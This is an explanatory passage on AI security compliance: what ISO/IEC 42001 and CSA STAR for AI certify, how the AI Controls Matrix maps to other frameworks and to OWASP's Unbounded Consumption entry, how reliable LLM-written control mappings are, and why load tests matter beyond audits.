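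The list of authorities for *incident reporting* is easy to write and then forget. Services Australia had an address for security reports, but OpenAI's message sat there for almost 36 hours. The matrix's control SEF-04 covers testing incident response. One simple test is to send a realistic report to the shop's own security address on a Saturday night and measure how long a reply takes.

An *audit* checks whether the company is doing the other six tasks. It can show that the shop has an inventory and that the inventory matches what the auditor found. But an auditor who looks only at the systems in the inventory won't discover the recruiters' tool.

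### What ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI attest

Customers can't inspect every supplier, so many ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for an *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks a company uses to manage its AI. A certificate means that an outside auditor found that the system met the standard, for the parts of the company listed on it. It doesn't mean that any particular model is safe or that a service will stay up.

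For example, its control A.4.5 requires the organisation to document the computing resources that an AI system uses, according to Aviso Consultancy's *System and computing resources*. The shop could probably satisfy this with an accurate page about its L40S card, without finding out how many long requests the card can handle.

The Cloud Security Alliance's own programme, STAR for AI, uses the matrix. At Level 1, a company answers the alliance's questionnaire about itself (320 questions in version 1.1) and submits the answers to a public registry. A Level 1 entry shows only that the company has made these statements, but it is still useful because a customer can compare the answers with its own experience and complain about a false one. At Level 2, a third party audits the company and certifies it. If the shop can't do without a service, it should ask for Level 2.

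Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls have an equivalent in other frameworks:

| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

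An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a company meets the matrix, since 102 of the controls go at least partly beyond the standard. The ratings need even more caution, because AIUC-1 is rated "High" although it has no match for 104 of the controls (42%), a larger share than the AI Act leaves unmatched. Bregkou gives it that rating because it deliberately leaves 97 of those controls to other standards. AIUC-1 leaves out business continuity, among other subjects, so a customer who worries mainly about outages should ask an AIUC-1 supplier which other certificate covers outages.

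The table shows only how much of the matrix has a counterpart in the AI Act, so it also can't show whether a company complies with the Act. A company could implement all 247 controls and still miss a duty that exists only in the Act.

### From OWASP's 2026 entry to the matrix

For Unbounded Consumption, the practical question is which of the matrix's controls help with the things OWASP's 2026 entry describes. Invicti quotes the entry as naming crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as ways to run up costs. Matching these, and the three cost controls the entry asks for, by subject to the control titles in version 1.0.3 gives the following table, which is not the mapping in OWASP's own appendix:

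| In OWASP's 2026 entry | Closest controls in the matrix | What the shop should add |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted prompts | AIS-08, Input Validation | A cap on the length of answers |
| Stolen credentials | IAM-14 and IAM-15, on authentication and secrets | A spending limit for each key |
| Manipulated workflows | AIS-15, Prompt Differentiation; IAM-19, Agent Access Restriction | A way to stop a task that has started |
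| Token-aware cost controls | I&S-02, Capacity and Resource Planning | A token budget for each visitor |
| Spending caps | I&S-02, at a stretch | A maximum bill, tested |
| Circuit breakers for agents | AIS-11, Agents Security Boundaries; GRC-15, Human Supervision | Limits on steps, delegation and cost |

The AI Controls Matrix covers stolen credentials well but financial loss poorly. It has no obvious place for spending caps, perhaps because the taxonomy behind it didn't include money among the things to protect. Someone who used only the matrix could plan capacity carefully without ever setting a spending limit.

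The Cloud Security Alliance gives more concrete advice in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, which recommends six measures for the 2025 version of the entry: rate limits and quotas, usage monitoring, blocking runaway agents, limiting functions by type of user, live alerts, and manual approval of expensive actions. Quotas could include a token budget or a spending cap, but the advice doesn't mention either of these or a cap on answer length.

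A company that starts from OWASP's separate online tool may not find the AI Controls Matrix. In the spring of 2026, Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* listed 20 frameworks, including MAESTRO, the alliance's method for finding threats to AI systems, but not the matrix. By September, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) covered 25, so the current list is worth checking.

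### How far to trust a mapping

Open Security Architecture's mapping gives NIST's catalogue an average score of 74.4% for how well it covers the matrix, but several of the mapping's explanations don't match the controls they belong to. It explains AIS-12, Source Code Management, as if it were about monitoring a running model, and AIS-14, AI Cache Protection, as if it were about where a model came from. A score based on such explanations is far less precise than the decimal place suggests. Because of the same errors, the mapping's short list for denial of service is only a starting point.

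Companies increasingly use language models to write control mappings. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) tested how well this works by having a model sort 20 controls from the matrix by what they do, such as preventing a loss or supporting a decision. The model agreed closely with a human expert, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it matched the answers Voicu derived from published mappings on only 7 of 11 controls. When she reworded a control without changing its meaning, the model's answer changed about one time in five.

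The model did worst on pairs of controls with similar wording but different purposes. It correctly distinguished controls that assess a threat from controls that resist one in three of eight pairs. Eight pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, and some of the published mappings may also be wrong. Still, this distinction matters most for availability. Monitoring GPU memory and limiting each visitor's use of it sound similar in a spreadsheet, but only the limit stops a visitor from using all the memory.

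Even a perfect mapping would not show how much of a threat each control removes. The tag "Denial of Service" on a control means only that someone considered the control relevant to that threat. How much the control helps depends on settings that the matrix leaves to the company. For example, a company that limits requests to ten a minute and one that limits them to 10,000 a minute would both count as having the control.

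An audit can pass for the same reason. Suppose the shop's policy is to allow each visitor ten requests a minute. The auditor sends eleven requests within a minute, and the last one fails, as the policy requires. The next day, ten visitors each send ten requests a minute and ask for 20,000 tokens each time. They are all within the limit, but together they request two million tokens a minute, and the chatbot stops answering everyone else. The auditor made no mistake, because nobody had asked whether the limit was enough to keep the chatbot available.

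More detailed scoring systems don't fully solve this. Guilherme Junior's tool distinguishes a self-assessed score, for which a company only ticks boxes, from a "tool-validated" score, which requires test results for at least 20 of the tool's 41 risks. A company could reach the higher level without testing Unbounded Consumption, and the tests that the project lists by name don't include one for it. That list may be out of date, since the page gives a larger number of tests elsewhere.

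For availability, the shop should therefore give the auditor the results of a load test as well as the policy. It should set the pass mark in advance, such as 99% of ordinary visitors seeing the first word within five seconds. The test should recreate a busy hour, add long requests from one account and then from 50, and record how many ordinary visitors the limits blocked. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the serving engine or the limits, because an audit doesn't cover changes made after it.
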